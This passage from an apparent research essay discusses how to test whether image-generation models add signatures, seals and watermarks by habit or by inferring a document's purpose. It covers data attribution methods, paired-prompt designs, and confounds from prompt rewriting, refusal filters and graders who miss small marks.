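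- *AnyText2* (2024) adds "with watermarks" or "no watermarks" to the captions, and users can then put "no watermarks" in a prompt.

Neither method is as clean as painting the signatures out. Under the first, the network's input still contains the signature, though training doesn't reward drawing one. The second ties the mark to a word, which is useful for a product but changes the association the experiment is supposed to measure.

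The researchers can then run the purpose test on the retrained model. If they remove 90% of all signatures from the training data, a habit of signing should weaken everywhere. If the model signs far fewer retirement cards but still signs the forger's canvas, that would be hard to explain by how often cartoons are signed.

### Tracing a mark to training images

Retraining shows what a group of pictures contributes, while *data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) used data attribution to compare recall with reasoning in two language models. It estimated how much each of 5 million training documents affected the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions.

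They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents. With the smaller model, they found the answer for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. With the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Documents that influenced the answer to one question about the slope of a line also tended to influence answers to other slope questions with different numbers, and many of them explained how to calculate a slope. Control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly didn't share influential documents.

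Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample of the training data, so the models could have relied on rare documents outside it. They consider this unlikely, partly because the sample did include documents with answers to many of the reasoning steps, and these weren't among the most influential.

Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for image models, but the tools now exist. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) train a fast image search to imitate a slow method based on machine unlearning. The search finds influential training images for Stable Diffusion in a few seconds. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) produces separate rankings for the subject, style and background of a generated picture. A fourth ranking for signatures, seals and watermarks would be a natural addition.

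*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) may offer the best method for tracing a signature in the corner of a picture. The method builds on Kamb and Ganguli's patch theory and scores each training image by how well its patches match those of the generated picture under added noise. A researcher could add up only the scores for the patches that contain the signature. The method needs the training images but not the model. This is also a weakness, because two models trained on the same images would get the same attribution for the same picture. Researchers check such scores by training many models on random subsets of the data and testing whether the scores predict how the models' errors change.

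One way to summarise the result is to scale the scores so that they add up to 1 and calculate

effective number of sources = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²)

where wᵢ is the share of training image i. If one drawing accounts for 90% of a signature and ten others for 1% each, the effective number is about 1.2, which suggests retrieval. If 200 drawings contribute equally, it is 200.

Finding that many training images influenced a seal wouldn't distinguish pattern completion from task inference, since both draw on many examples. Comparing results across questions might help a little. If a model has learned what official documents need, the same training pictures of stamped papers should influence the seals on many different documents but have little effect on the worksheets. But a model that had only learned to associate documents with stamps would produce the same result.

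### Purposes that come with marks

That link is also the most serious problem with the four versions, because it could lead a system to put a seal on the film prop without working out why a clerk would accept it.

The best remedy is to use pairs of purposes that are worded almost identically, where one calls for a seal and the other doesn't. For example, a prompt could request the sheet as it looked on the evening after the magistrate approved it, or on the morning before. Another could request a worksheet that shows trainee customs officers either a valid permit or an application still waiting for a decision. If the model adds seals to the approved documents and not to the others, the words "magistrate" and "worksheet" can't be responsible. If the training set is open, the researchers can also search its captions for each purpose and count how often the matching pictures have marks.

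Even so, they can never be sure that a condition is new to the model. Wu and colleagues had the same problem with their altered tasks. They also point out the opposite risk, that a model may score lower because the altered task is harder, not because the model relies on habit.

### Hidden rewriting and company filters

If a commercial system's planner adds "a red official seal" to the prompt before the renderer receives it, the picture is evidence about the whole system, but not about the renderer. Yang and colleagues left closed systems such as Nano Banana Pro out of their tests because it is unclear whether one model does all the work. Researchers who test such a system should present the result as a finding about the product and give the version and date.

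Company filters may cause more trouble, since a request for an official-looking document can resemble a request for a forgery. Suppose a system refuses 25 of 105 document requests and puts seals on 64 of the remaining 80, or 80%. The true rate could be anywhere from 61%, if it would have left all 25 refused pictures unsealed, to 85%, if it would have sealed them all. With the worksheets at 60%, the effect of the purpose could be anywhere from 1 to 25 points. Using invented provinces and film props in the requests should reduce refusals, and the researchers should publish how many there were in each version.

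### Graders who miss small marks

*ArtiFade* (2024) shows an example of a small watermark that viewers may not notice at first glance but that clearly degrades what a model learns from the picture.

Missed seals make the purpose seem to matter less than it does. If graders find 80% of the real seals and wrongly report one in 5% of the unsealed pictures, true rates of 80% and 60% would be measured as 65% and 50%. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 15, and the required sample grows from 105 images per version to about 223.

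Automated graders can also get the direction of an effect wrong. When Gonuguntla swapped the boxes in the plans, a widely used method that asks a vision model about the layout scored the damaged pictures higher (0.68 against 0.62). A detector that measured the objects' positions picked up the damage. Gonuguntla had concluded in an earlier version of the project, partly because of that scoring method, that replacing the model's plans with correct ones made the pictures worse. With better scoring, corrected plans and matched controls, the replacements improved accuracy by 13 points.

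Graders looking for seals should see enlarged crops of each picture's corners and edges, without the prompt, so that they don't expect a seal because the picture shows a document. The researchers should also add seals of known sizes to some pictures to measure how many the graders miss.

### Results that would stay ambiguous

If hardly any picture has a seal, the company may have trained the system to avoid marks, or the renderer may be bad at drawing them. Explicitly requesting a seal would distinguish between these explanations, but neither result would show whether the system had understood the purpose.

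If the purpose changes the ink paintings but not the photographs, the system may be using the purpose only to strengthen or weaken an existing habit. It may also have inferred that the photograph needed a seal but failed to add one. Explicitly asking for a seal would again help distinguish these explanations.

If seals appear on 60% of the documents and 60% of the worksheets, a sample of 105 images per version is still consistent with a true difference of up to about 13 points. The experiment would probably not detect an effect if the purpose determined whether a seal appeared in only one picture in ten.

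Seals could also appear only on the documents and match those on one known scroll, down to their arrangement. The system would then have inferred that the sheet needed seals and retrieved them from a training image. Seal rates alone would suggest only inference, while a copy detector alone would suggest only retrieval.
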